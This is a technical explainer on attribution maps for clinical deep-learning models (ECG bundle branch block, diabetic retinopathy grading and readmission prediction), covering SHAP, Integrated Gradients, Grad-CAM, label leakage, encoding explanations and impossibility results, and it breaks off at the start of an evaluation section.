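# Explaining clinical deep-learning models for bundle branch block, diabetic retinopathy and hospital readmission

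## Three clinical prediction tasks and how their models are explained

Deep learning fits large neural networks to examples. A network computes a prediction from an input, such as a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the predictions match labels that people supplied. Hospitals and researchers use these networks to read tests and estimate patients' risks, but a network returns only a number, without reasons. An attribution map is one attempt to explain the prediction. It gives each part of the input (a time point, a pixel or a word) a score meant to show how much that part influenced the prediction, and it is often drawn as a heatmap.

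Three applications illustrate most of the difficulties with attribution maps: detecting bundle branch block in electrocardiograms, grading diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs, and predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) trained a model for each task and ran up to ten attribution methods on it.

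### Bundle branch block on the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A lead is the voltage between two points on the body, plotted against time. The standard recording has 12 leads. Six (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) use electrodes on the limbs, and six (V1 to V6) use electrodes across the chest, from V1 just right of the breastbone to V6 on the left side. The line for a chest lead rises when the electrical wave moves towards that lead's electrode and falls when it moves away.

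*Bundle Branch Block and Fascicular Block* (Mitchell, 2024) describes the route of the electrical impulse in a normal heartbeat. The impulse starts in the sinus node, spreads through the two upper chambers, pauses at the atrioventricular node and travels down fibres called the bundle of His. The bundle divides into a right and a left branch, one for each ventricle (the lower, pumping chambers). On an electrocardiogram, the upper chambers produce a small bump called the P wave. The ventricles then produce the QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike with a dip (Q), a peak (R) and a second dip (S). The T wave follows as the ventricles recover. When both branches work, the ventricles activate together and the QRS complex lasts no more than 0.11 seconds.

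When one branch fails, its ventricle activates late because the impulse has to cross from the other side through ordinary muscle, which conducts more slowly. The QRS complex widens and changes shape. In right bundle branch block (RBBB), the right ventricle activates last. Lead V1, which lies close to it, shows a second peak, so the complex looks like an M, while leads I and V6 show a long S wave. In left bundle branch block (LBBB), the leads that face the left ventricle show a broad, notched R wave.

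*AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009) gives numerical criteria for these shapes. Complete RBBB in an adult requires a QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds, the double peak in V1 or V2, and an S wave in I and V6 that lasts longer than the R wave or more than 40 milliseconds. Complete LBBB has the same QRS threshold, and its other criteria include the notched R wave in I, aVL, V5 and V6, no q wave in I, V5 or V6, and more than 60 milliseconds from the start of the complex to the R peak in V5 and V6. A block with a QRS complex between 110 and 120 milliseconds counts as incomplete. According to Mitchell, RBBB without other heart disease causes no symptoms and does not appear to raise the risk of later cardiac events, whereas LBBB more often accompanies structural heart disease and carries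 a higher risk of death.

Most public work on the task uses the dataset that Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) released in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. It contains 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients, made between 1989 and 1996. Cardiologists wrote the initial report for about two thirds of the recordings. The ECG machine's software wrote it for another 31%, and most of those have incomplete information on whether a human checked the result.

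The usual model is a convolutional network, the most common type in ECG research according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026). It slides small filters along the signal, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. A ResNet adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, making very deep networks trainable. Jethani and colleagues' 34-layer one-dimensional ResNet reached an AUROC of 0.997 using lead V1 alone. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

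Two details of that experiment affect how its heatmaps should be read. A network given only lead V1 cannot apply the S-wave criterion, which concerns leads I and V6. RBBB made up 7.75% of the experiment's 21,430 recordings, or about 1,660, which matches the sum of the 542 complete and 1,118 incomplete blocks that Wagner and colleagues counted. The label therefore probably covers both forms. If so, about two thirds of the positive cases are incomplete blocks, which are milder than the textbook picture.

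### Diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs

In diabetic retinopathy, prolonged high blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The first visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots. Later signs are haemorrhages, yellowish deposits of fat called hard exudates, pale "cotton wool" spots, veins that swell and narrow like a string of beads, and abnormal small vessels within the retina. In the last stage, fragile new vessels grow and bleed easily. Many people notice nothing until late, so doctors screen people with diabetes by photographing the retina.

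Clinical trials already used a detailed staging system for diabetic retinopathy, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) considered it impractical for everyday use because it had too many levels and required comparing each eye with standard photographs. *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003) presents a simpler scale developed by 31 people from 16 countries. The scale's five levels correspond to the grades 0 to 4 that models predict.

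| Grade | Name | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms, but less than severe |
| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, or beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one |
| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye |

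A retinal image can be given grade 1 for diabetic retinopathy because of a single dot a few pixels wide, and grade 3 because of the number of haemorrhages across the whole retina. A heatmap can mark where the haemorrhages are, but it has no natural way to show that their number was the reason for the grade.

The standard public collection comes from EyePACS, an American screening network whose photographs were used in a 2015 competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Jethani and colleagues describe 88,702 images, of which 73.5% are normal and 2% proliferative. They resized the images to 544 by 544 pixels and trained DenseNet121, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as is common when medical images are scarce. The model reached an AUROC of 0.947.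 That figure pools the decisions on five grades, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.997 for a yes-or-no ECG label.

### Readmission from discharge summaries

A discharge summary is the document a hospital doctor writes when a patient leaves. It gives the reason for admission, the history of the illness, past conditions, examination findings, what happened during the stay and the final diagnoses. Some patients have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Hospitals try to predict which ones so that they can direct scarce help (a phone call, a nurse's visit, a check of the medicines) to the people most likely to need it. Hospitals in the United States also have a financial motive, because since 2012 the public insurer Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose readmission rates for certain conditions are higher than expected.

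MIMIC-IV holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Its text collection has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-Note*). Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement to open the files.

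The usual text model is a clinical version of BERT. BERT splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer recomputes a numerical representation of every token from all the others. Developers first train it to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, which here includes discharge summaries, and then train it further on the prediction task. Jethani and colleagues cut the notes into segments of 128 tokens. They also balanced the data, keeping 2,963 admissions that led to a readmission and an equal number that did not. That proportion of readmissions is far higher than on a real ward, so the model's raw probabilities would overstate the risk there. The model's AUROC was 0.775.

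### What the input can settle

RBBB and retinopathy grades describe the input, so a cardiologist with all 12 leads or an ophthalmologist with a good photograph can see nearly everything that determines the label. Readmission is a future event that depends on whether a wound becomes infected next week, whether the patient can get to the pharmacy, and whether someone at home notices a decline. Much of this never enters the note, and Johnson and colleagues removed the Social History section from the research copy to protect privacy. A better network or a more careful reader could not recover the missing facts.

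Tasks that use the same type of data can differ in whether clinicians know how to find the answer in it. Networks can also detect a weakly pumping heart from an ECG, with an AUROC of 0.93 in one study that Shaulian and colleagues review, although a human reader cannot see this in the same tracing. Jethani and colleagues give the example of diabetes, which a network can predict from an ECG even though practitioners do not yet know which part of the signal is informative.

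An expert can identify in advance the part of the tracing that shows RBBB, or outline the lesions in a photograph, and then compare the heatmap with that region, but no one can mark the correct words in a note for a readmission that has not happened yet. The correct prediction may also be uncertain, such as a 55% chance of readmission, in which case an adequate explanation has to include the reasons against readmission as well as the reasons for it.

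### How attribution methods compute their scores

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the input values and $f(x)$ the model's output for one class, such as the probability of RBBB. The common methods all explain one chosen class at a time, which can make a prediction look more certain than it is.

**Gradient saliency** measures sensitivity. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes by a tiny amount. Software obtains it for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, and the map often shows its absolute size:

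$$e_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A small gradient does not imply that an input was unimportant. If a model is already 99.9% certain, altering one pixel slightly changes nothing, even where that pixel belongs to the decisive lesion. Raw gradients also tend to look speckled, because they vary sharply between nearly identical inputs. **SmoothGrad** reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the input $n$ times and averaging the gradients:

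$$e_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

**Gradient × Input** multiplies each gradient by the value of the input, $e_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, this gives $w_ix_i$, which is exactly what each input contributed to the total. Deep networks are not linear, so this interpretation does not carry over exactly to them. On ECGs, the multiplication also gives a score of zero to any stretch where the voltage is zero, even if the flatness of that stretch strongly affected the model's output.

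**Integrated Gradients** deals with saturation by looking at the whole path from a reference input $\bar{x}$, called the baseline, to the real one. A flat tracing or a black image is a typical baseline. The method averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$e_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

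The function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ equals 12 at the point $(2,3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. Its gradients are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$. On the straight path from the baseline to the point, the inputs are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1, so the gradients are $12\alpha^2$ and $4\alpha^2$. The average of $\alpha^2$ over the path is 1/3, so the gradients average 4 and 4/3. Multiplying these by the distances 2 and 3 gives scores of 8 and 4, which add up to 12. Scores computed this way always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Gradient × Input at the same point gives 24 and 12, which add up to three times the output.

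In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With four steps, evaluated at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the scores in the example are 11.25 and 5.63; with 100 steps they are 8.12 and 4.06. The baseline matters more than the step count. If the baseline is $(0,3)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the first feature receives all 12 points and the second none, because the second no longer changes along the path. Both sets of scores are correct, because each is measured relative to its own baseline. In a retinal photograph with a black baseline, a dark haemorrhage tends to score low simply because its pixel values are close to the baseline.

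**Grad-CAM** works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the input. Such a layer consists of channels $A^k$, each a small grid of $h$ by $w$ cells that shows where some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for the channel, adds the weighted channels and discards negative values:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \beta_k A^k\Big), \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

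Software then stretches the small grid over the input. Grad-CAM is quick and produces smooth blobs that are easy to look at but coarse. The last convolutional layer of DenseNet121 reduces a 544-pixel photograph to 17 by 17 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a map from that layer cannot separate a microaneurysm from its surroundings. Jethani and colleagues did not apply Grad-CAM to their BERT model, which has no convolutional grid.

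**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the output and passes it backwards as if dividing a bill. Each unit $j$ in a layer holds some relevance $R_j$ and shares it among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_{m}w_{mj}+\varepsilon_j}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a small term with the same sign as the sum, which prevents division by numbers near zero. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2 (ignoring $\varepsilon_j$). The process repeats down to the input. LRP is a family of such rules, and different rules can give quite different maps for the same prediction. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) includes three versions of LRP among 13 gradient-based methods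 for ECGs. One of them, a SIGN variant, uses only the sign of the input voltage, so tall waves don't automatically receive more relevance.

**LIME** and **SHAP** need no access to the network's interior. They hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. Jethani and colleagues hid 0.08-second pieces of the ECG, 32-by-32-pixel blocks of the photograph, or single tokens, and put zeros or a mask token in their place. LIME makes many such copies, with different pieces hidden at random, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the list of visible pieces. Copies close to the original count for more, and a penalty keeps the formula simple. With $s_i = 1$ for a visible piece and $s_i = 0$ for a hidden one, and $m(x,s)$ for the masked input, it solves

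$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big(f(m(x,s)) - \phi_0 - \textstyle\sum_i s_i\phi_i\big)^2\Big] + \Omega(\phi)$$

and the coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores.

SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The score of a piece is its average effect on the output when it joins the pieces already visible, taken over all possible orders of joining. Let $v(S)$ be the output with only the pieces in $S$ visible, and $N$ the set of all $d$ pieces:

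$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only piece A, 0.3 with only piece B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its score is 0.3. Together the scores account for the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for real inputs, since a tracing cut into 125 pieces has $2^{125}$ subsets. SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. It is still slow. For 2,500 retinal images, Jethani and colleagues report 6,389 minutes for SHAP and 31 for Grad-CAM.

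Covering parts of a retinal image with black squares produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the network's output may reflect that unfamiliarity as much as the loss of the lesion.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores both add up to a change in the model's output, and LRP scores approximately add up to the output itself. This property fixes only the total, so it doesn't show that the individual scores are correct, although it is sometimes taken as a sign that they are. In the worked example, two different divisions of the same 12 points both had the required total.

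### Faithfulness, plausibility and clinical usefulness

An attribution map can succeed or fail in three separate ways. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician would look at, regardless of what the model used. Clinical usefulness is whether showing the map helps clinicians make better decisions, work faster or detect more of the model's errors.

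If a hospital records most of its RBBB patients on one old machine that leaves a faint electrical hum in the signal, a network trained there could learn to predict RBBB whenever the hum is present. It would then wrongly predict RBBB for a patient with normal conduction whose ECG was recorded on that machine.

One attribution method marks the QRS complex in V1. The map is plausible because a cardiologist looks there for RBBB, but it is unfaithful because the hum produced the prediction. It may do harm by supporting a wrong answer. A second method scatters its marks along the entire tracing, including the flat stretches between beats. This map is faithful but looks absurd. It is useful to a cardiologist who recognises the hum and so rejects the prediction, but one who sees only speckle will ignore it. For a patient who does have RBBB, the first map still misdescribes the model but may be useful,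 because it may help a tired junior doctor find the double peak faster.

People who judge heatmaps by eye are judging plausibility, though they often believe they are checking faithfulness. Gumpfer and colleagues warn against this confusion and state that their own comparison with diagnostic guidelines measures plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires computational tests on the model, and measuring usefulness requires experiments with clinicians. Anyone who cites an explanation in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) has to say which of these three properties the evidence supports.

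## How an explanation can make a prediction look too certain

A heatmap can mislead readers about how strongly the input supports a prediction, even if every word it highlights influenced the model. A doctor without time to read a whole discharge summary might read only the highlighted phrases. If those are the phrases that favour readmission, the doctor will probably overestimate the risk. Jethani and colleagues worked out the theory of this problem by defining an explanation as the part of the input with the highest scores, such as the top 10%, and comparing the probability of an outcome given the whole input with its probability given that part alone.

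### Chest pain that a patient denies

In clinical notes, "denies" means that the patient says they don't have a symptom. Jethani and colleagues imagine a patient whose summary includes "pt denies chest pain" and whose chance of readmission, based on the full note, is 55%. Without the word "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

Suppose, using two invented figures, that a reader who sees "denies" but not "chest pain" would put the chance of readmission at 30%, and a reader who sees neither would put it at 50%. To explain the class "readmission", SHAP averages each item's effect over the two orders in which the items can be added. "Chest pain" adds 0.30 if it comes first (from 50% to 80%) and 0.25 if it comes second (from 30% to 55%), so it scores 0.275. "Denies" subtracts 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so it scores −0.225. A display with room for one item therefore shows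 "chest pain", which suggests an 80% chance of readmission. For the class "no readmission", both signs flip, so the display shows "denies" and the chance of readmission appears to be 30%.

Now suppose that a researcher tests these explanations on past patients and always explains the outcome that really occurred. Of 100 patients with this note, 55 return within 30 days, and their displays suggest an 80% chance of readmission. The other 45 stay at home, and theirs suggest a 70% chance of no readmission. A common measure of such predictions is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, where 0 is perfect. The expected values are

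$$\text{full note: } 0.55\ln 0.55 + 0.45\ln 0.45 \approx -0.69$$

$$\text{explanation: } 0.55\ln 0.80 + 0.45\ln 0.70 \approx -0.28$$

Hiding part of the note appears to improve the prediction, which is impossible for anyone who has only the note. The extra information came from the researcher, who used the outcome to choose the class. This is label leakage, in which the choice of what to show reveals more about the outcome than the full input does.

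In a clinic nobody knows the outcome yet, so the software explains the class that the model predicts. In this example the model predicts readmission for all 100 patients, and the expected log-likelihood is $0.55\ln 0.80 + 0.45\ln 0.20 \approx -0.85$, which is worse than the full note's score. The average score no longer makes the method look better than it is, but each doctor still sees evidence for an 80% chance of readmission when the full note supports 55%.

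### The three lemmas

A class-dependent method computes a map $e(x,c)$ from an input $x$ and a class $c$, and the map differs between at least two classes. The common attribution methods all work this way. A class-independent method computes $e(x)$ from the input alone. A predicted-label-dependent method is a class-dependent method that always explains the model's most probable class, $\hat y$. Since $\hat y$ depends only on $x$, so does the map, and the method formally counts as class-independent.

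Let $F(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ given the input, and let $x_{\text{top}_n(e)}$ be the $n$% of the input with the highest scores.

**Lemma 1.** For some class-dependent method that receives the true label, some data distribution and some $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big].$$

The proof is an example with two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability $x_1/2 + 1/4$. The method shows $x_1$ when its value favours the label that occurred, and otherwise shows the uninformative constant. If $x_1 = 0.2$, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35. If the label is 0, the method shows $x_1$, and label 0 keeps its probability of 0.65. If the label is 1, the method hides $x_1$, which raises the probability of label 1 from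 0.35 to 0.5. The probability of the true label never falls and sometimes rises, so the average rises.

**Lemma 2.** No class-independent method satisfies that inequality, whatever the data. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If the display depends only on $x$, it cannot contain more information about $y$ than $x$ does. The lemma applies to averages and exact probabilities. A network trained on finite data only approximates $F$, so measured scores can cross the limit slightly without any leakage.

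**Lemma 3.** For some predicted-label-dependent method, some input that can occur and some $n$,

$$F(\hat y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,\hat y))}) > F(\hat y \mid x).$$

The proof is again an example, with two yes-or-no features and three classes. The predicted class is certain when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and has a probability of 50% otherwise. The method shows $x_1$ when $x_1 = 1$ and shows $x_2$ when $x_1 = 0$.

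| Share of cases | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Feature shown | Probability from the full input | Probability from the feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | $x_1$ | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | $x_1$ | 100% | 75% |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | $x_2$ | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | $x_2$ | 50% | 90% |

The display overstates the prediction in half of the cases and understates it in another 40%. Lemma 2 limits only the average, so it is compatible with both errors.

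Lemmas 1 and 3 show that class-dependent methods can exaggerate how certain a prediction is, but they don't show how often Grad-CAM or SHAP does so on real ECGs, photographs and notes.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods as the alternative. Such a method is class-independent, and it favours displays that leave the probabilities of all classes close to what they were for the full input. One way to measure closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

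$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ departs from $p$.

The KL divergence follows from the usual way of scoring explanations. An inclusion curve plots predictive performance as more of the highest-scored input becomes visible, and the area under it is the iAUC. For one input and one displayed subset $x_S$, the expected log-likelihood splits into two parts:

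$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim F(y\mid x)}\big[\log F(y\mid x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim F(y\mid x)}\big[\log F(y\mid x)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(y\mid x)\,\|\,F(y\mid x_S)\big).$$

The first part is the same for every explanation. Therefore, among methods without access to the true label, the one with the highest iAUC has the smallest KL divergence, averaged over inputs and all values of $n$.

In the chest-pain example, the divergence is 0.16 for the display that suggests 80%, 0.13 for the one that suggests 30%, and zero if both items are visible. A distribution-aware method therefore shows both items if there is room. If there is room for only one, it selects "denies", which has the slightly lower divergence, and the reader underestimates the risk. The method removes the bias towards one class, but a display too short to hold the evidence on both sides cannot convey 55%, whichever words are shown.

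SHAP-KL, one of two baseline methods that Jethani and colleagues built on this idea, replaces the probability of one class in the Shapley formula with the value

$$v_x(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{surr}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y\mid m(x,s))\big),$$

where $m(x,s)$ is again the masked input. The surrogate $p_{\text{surr}}$ is a second network, trained on randomly masked inputs so that it can predict from any subset. The other method, FastSHAP-KL, trains a further network to output the scores in one pass.

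Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, interpret this value in terms of coding. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes with a code designed for the partial input instead of the full one. They also prove that the scores add up to the divergence between the prediction for this patient and the prediction with nothing visible. If a patient's risk is close to the average, the total is therefore close to zero, however strong the opposing evidence is. With the illustrative numbers above, SHAP-KL gives "denies" 0.015 and "chest pain" −0.010. A heatmap of these scores would look almost blank, although the two items move the probability by 20 to 30 percentage points. The scores also don't show which class a feature favours, because a high score means only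 that the feature helps to recover the full prediction.

### Questions about one class

That missing direction matters when someone asks about a particular class. Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent maps for this purpose, provided the class is the same for every input. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted probability that it will do so, and is less interested in evidence for the opposite outcome. Similarly, an ophthalmologist might ask which areas of a photograph count towards proliferative retinopathy. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) also starts from the need to explain why a model predicted one class rather than others, and computes a separate map for each class.

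A class-dependent map can make a prediction look too certain if readers take it as a summary of all the evidence. Jethani and colleagues advise users to look at the maps for the other classes too, which for retinopathy means five heatmaps per photograph, and they concede that this may be an unrealistic burden. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each feature with a set of proportions across the classes, so a single explanation covers the whole distribution and still shows which classes each feature supports.

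### Information hidden in the selection

A method with no access to the outcome can still convey information through which features it selects. In the table for Lemma 3, the method shows $x_2$ only if $x_1 = 0$. A reader who sees $x_2 = 0` and knows this rule can infer that $x_1 = 0$ and arrive at 50%, while a reader who uses only the visible value arrives at 90%.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this gap into a definition. Let $E_v$ equal 1 if the method selects the subset $v$ and 0 if it selects another. The explanation is encoding if, for some displays that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on the selection after the visible values $a$ are fixed:

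$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

For a non-encoding explanation, the fact that the method chose these features tells the reader nothing more about the label.

An extreme example is a method that displays a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither value is relevant to pneumonia, yet anyone who knows the rule can make the diagnosis from which one is displayed. A more realistic example involves troponin, a blood test for heart injury. Images of the heart help to predict death in a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if troponin is normal. A method that displays the relevant image but never the troponin result leaves out the reason that image was selected.

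Encoding can also make a prediction look less certain than it is. Puli and colleagues analyse a case with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ with 90% probability if $c = 1$, and copies $b$ with 90% probability if $c = 0$. An encoding explanation shows only $a$ when $c = 1$ and only $b$ when $c = 0$. A reader who doesn't see $c$ gives the label a 70% probability of matching the coin shown, when the correct figure is 90%. The expected log-likelihood of this explanation is about −0.44, against −0.69 for one that always shows $c$, so a score based on predictive power favours the encoding explanation if only one coin can be shown.

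This is a weakness of the inclusion curve as well, because it uses the same kind of score. Puli and colleagues call the score EVAL-X and prove that an explanation which reaches its highest possible value cannot be encoding. Under a tight size limit that value may be out of reach, and encoding explanations can then outrank honest ones. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

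The mutual information $I$ measures how much the selection reveals about the label once the visible values are known, and is zero for non-encoding explanations. For any encoding and any non-encoding explanation, a large enough $\alpha$ ranks the non-encoding one higher. In practice, the penalty requires training a separate model, and errors in that model can make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

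Puli and colleagues tested EVAL-X and STRIPE-X on images made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. On EVAL-X, an explanation that showed only the relevant animal scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for one that always showed the same patch. On STRIPE-X, the first explanation did worse, scoring −0.87 against −0.61. REAL-X, which learns to select a small subset of the input, is distribution-aware by Jethani and colleagues' classification. When it could select only one patch, it made the encoding choice of showing the relevant animal on every image. A distribution-aware method can therefore still produce explanations that encode.

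*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) nevertheless lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. The paper studies systems in which one network selects features and another predicts from them. When the two are trained together, the second can learn to predict from which features the first one selected. If ice cream sells only above 25 °C and 60% of days are that warm, the selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day. The predictor learns that a blank means warm, and temperature then appears unimportant on 60% of days. Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual training objective rewards this. REAL-X prevents it by training the predictor separately on random selections. However, the selector can still base its choice on features that it then hides, which is what Puli and colleagues detected.

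Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) set a stricter standard in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. They use "label leakage" for roughly what Puli and colleagues call encoding, and add "feature leakage", in which the selection reveals the values of hidden features. They prove that a selector avoids both if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it displays. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by uncovering features step by step and basing each decision only on those already visible. Most heatmaps cut down to their top 10% would fail, because software computes the scores from the entire input before hiding any of it.

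### Limits on any ranking or score

Even without leakage, no single attribution map, however well computed, gives the most predictive subset of features at every size. Jethani and colleagues describe three features, of which $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict the label perfectly together but poorly on their own, while $x_3$ alone is almost perfect. The best single feature is $x_3$, but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$. A ranking cannot give both, because its top two features always include its top one. It is therefore unsafe to call the brightest 10% of a heatmap "the most predictive 10%".

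Correlated features create another conflict, between keeping a ranking of feature importance across a whole dataset stable and making it reflect each model. If two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can produce an equally good model that reverses their order of importance. A ranking then can't stay the same across models without misdescribing some of them or declaring a tie. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

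*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete refers to the adding-up property that both methods share. Linear means, roughly, that the scores for a sum of simpler models are the sums of those models' scores. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering questions about how a model behaves near a given input.

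Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.8 at the patient's value. In model A, the output rises steadily between the two points and beyond. In model B, it climbs to 0.9, then falls, and is still falling as it passes 0.8 at the patient's value. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the change in output, which is 0.6 in both models. A slightly higher value would raise the predicted risk in A and lower it in B, so any rule that infers the direction from the score gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one. If such a rule is treated as a diagnostic test, the sensitivity and specificity it can guarantee add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. When the attribution method also satisfies linearity, the argument extends to models with many features.

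The theorem is about the worst case. A particular trained network may behave smoothly enough for its scores to be informative, but a researcher cannot tell this from the scores alone. The theorem does not cover gradient saliency, which is not complete, and the sign of the raw gradient can be used to answer the question about models A and B if the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs. For example, a researcher can test whether a narrower QRS complex would change an RBBB prediction by narrowing the complex in the recording and running the network again.

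## A test on all three tasks that keeps only the highlighted input

The three lemmas do not establish whether common attribution methods exaggerate certainty on real clinical data. Jethani and colleagues tested this on their ECG, retina and readmission models. They hid all but the highest-scored part of each input and measured how well a network could predict the label from what remained. If a map ranks the informative parts first, the network should predict well from a small part of the input.

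### From a heatmap to a single score

The network that does the scoring, called the surrogate evaluation model, is of the same kind as the surrogate in SHAP-KL and learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Its weights $\beta$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y\mid m(x,s);\beta)\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the random selection of visible pieces and $m(x,s)$ is again the masked input. Nobody knows $F(y \mid x)$, but raising the surrogate's log-probability for the labels in the training data has the same effect. A perfectly trained surrogate would return the true probability of each label for any subset of the input.

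An attribution method then scores every piece of a test input, and the software keeps the top $n$%, rounding up. The top 10% is about one second of tracing (13 of the 125 pieces), 29 of the 289 blocks in a photograph, or 13 of the 128 tokens in a text segment.

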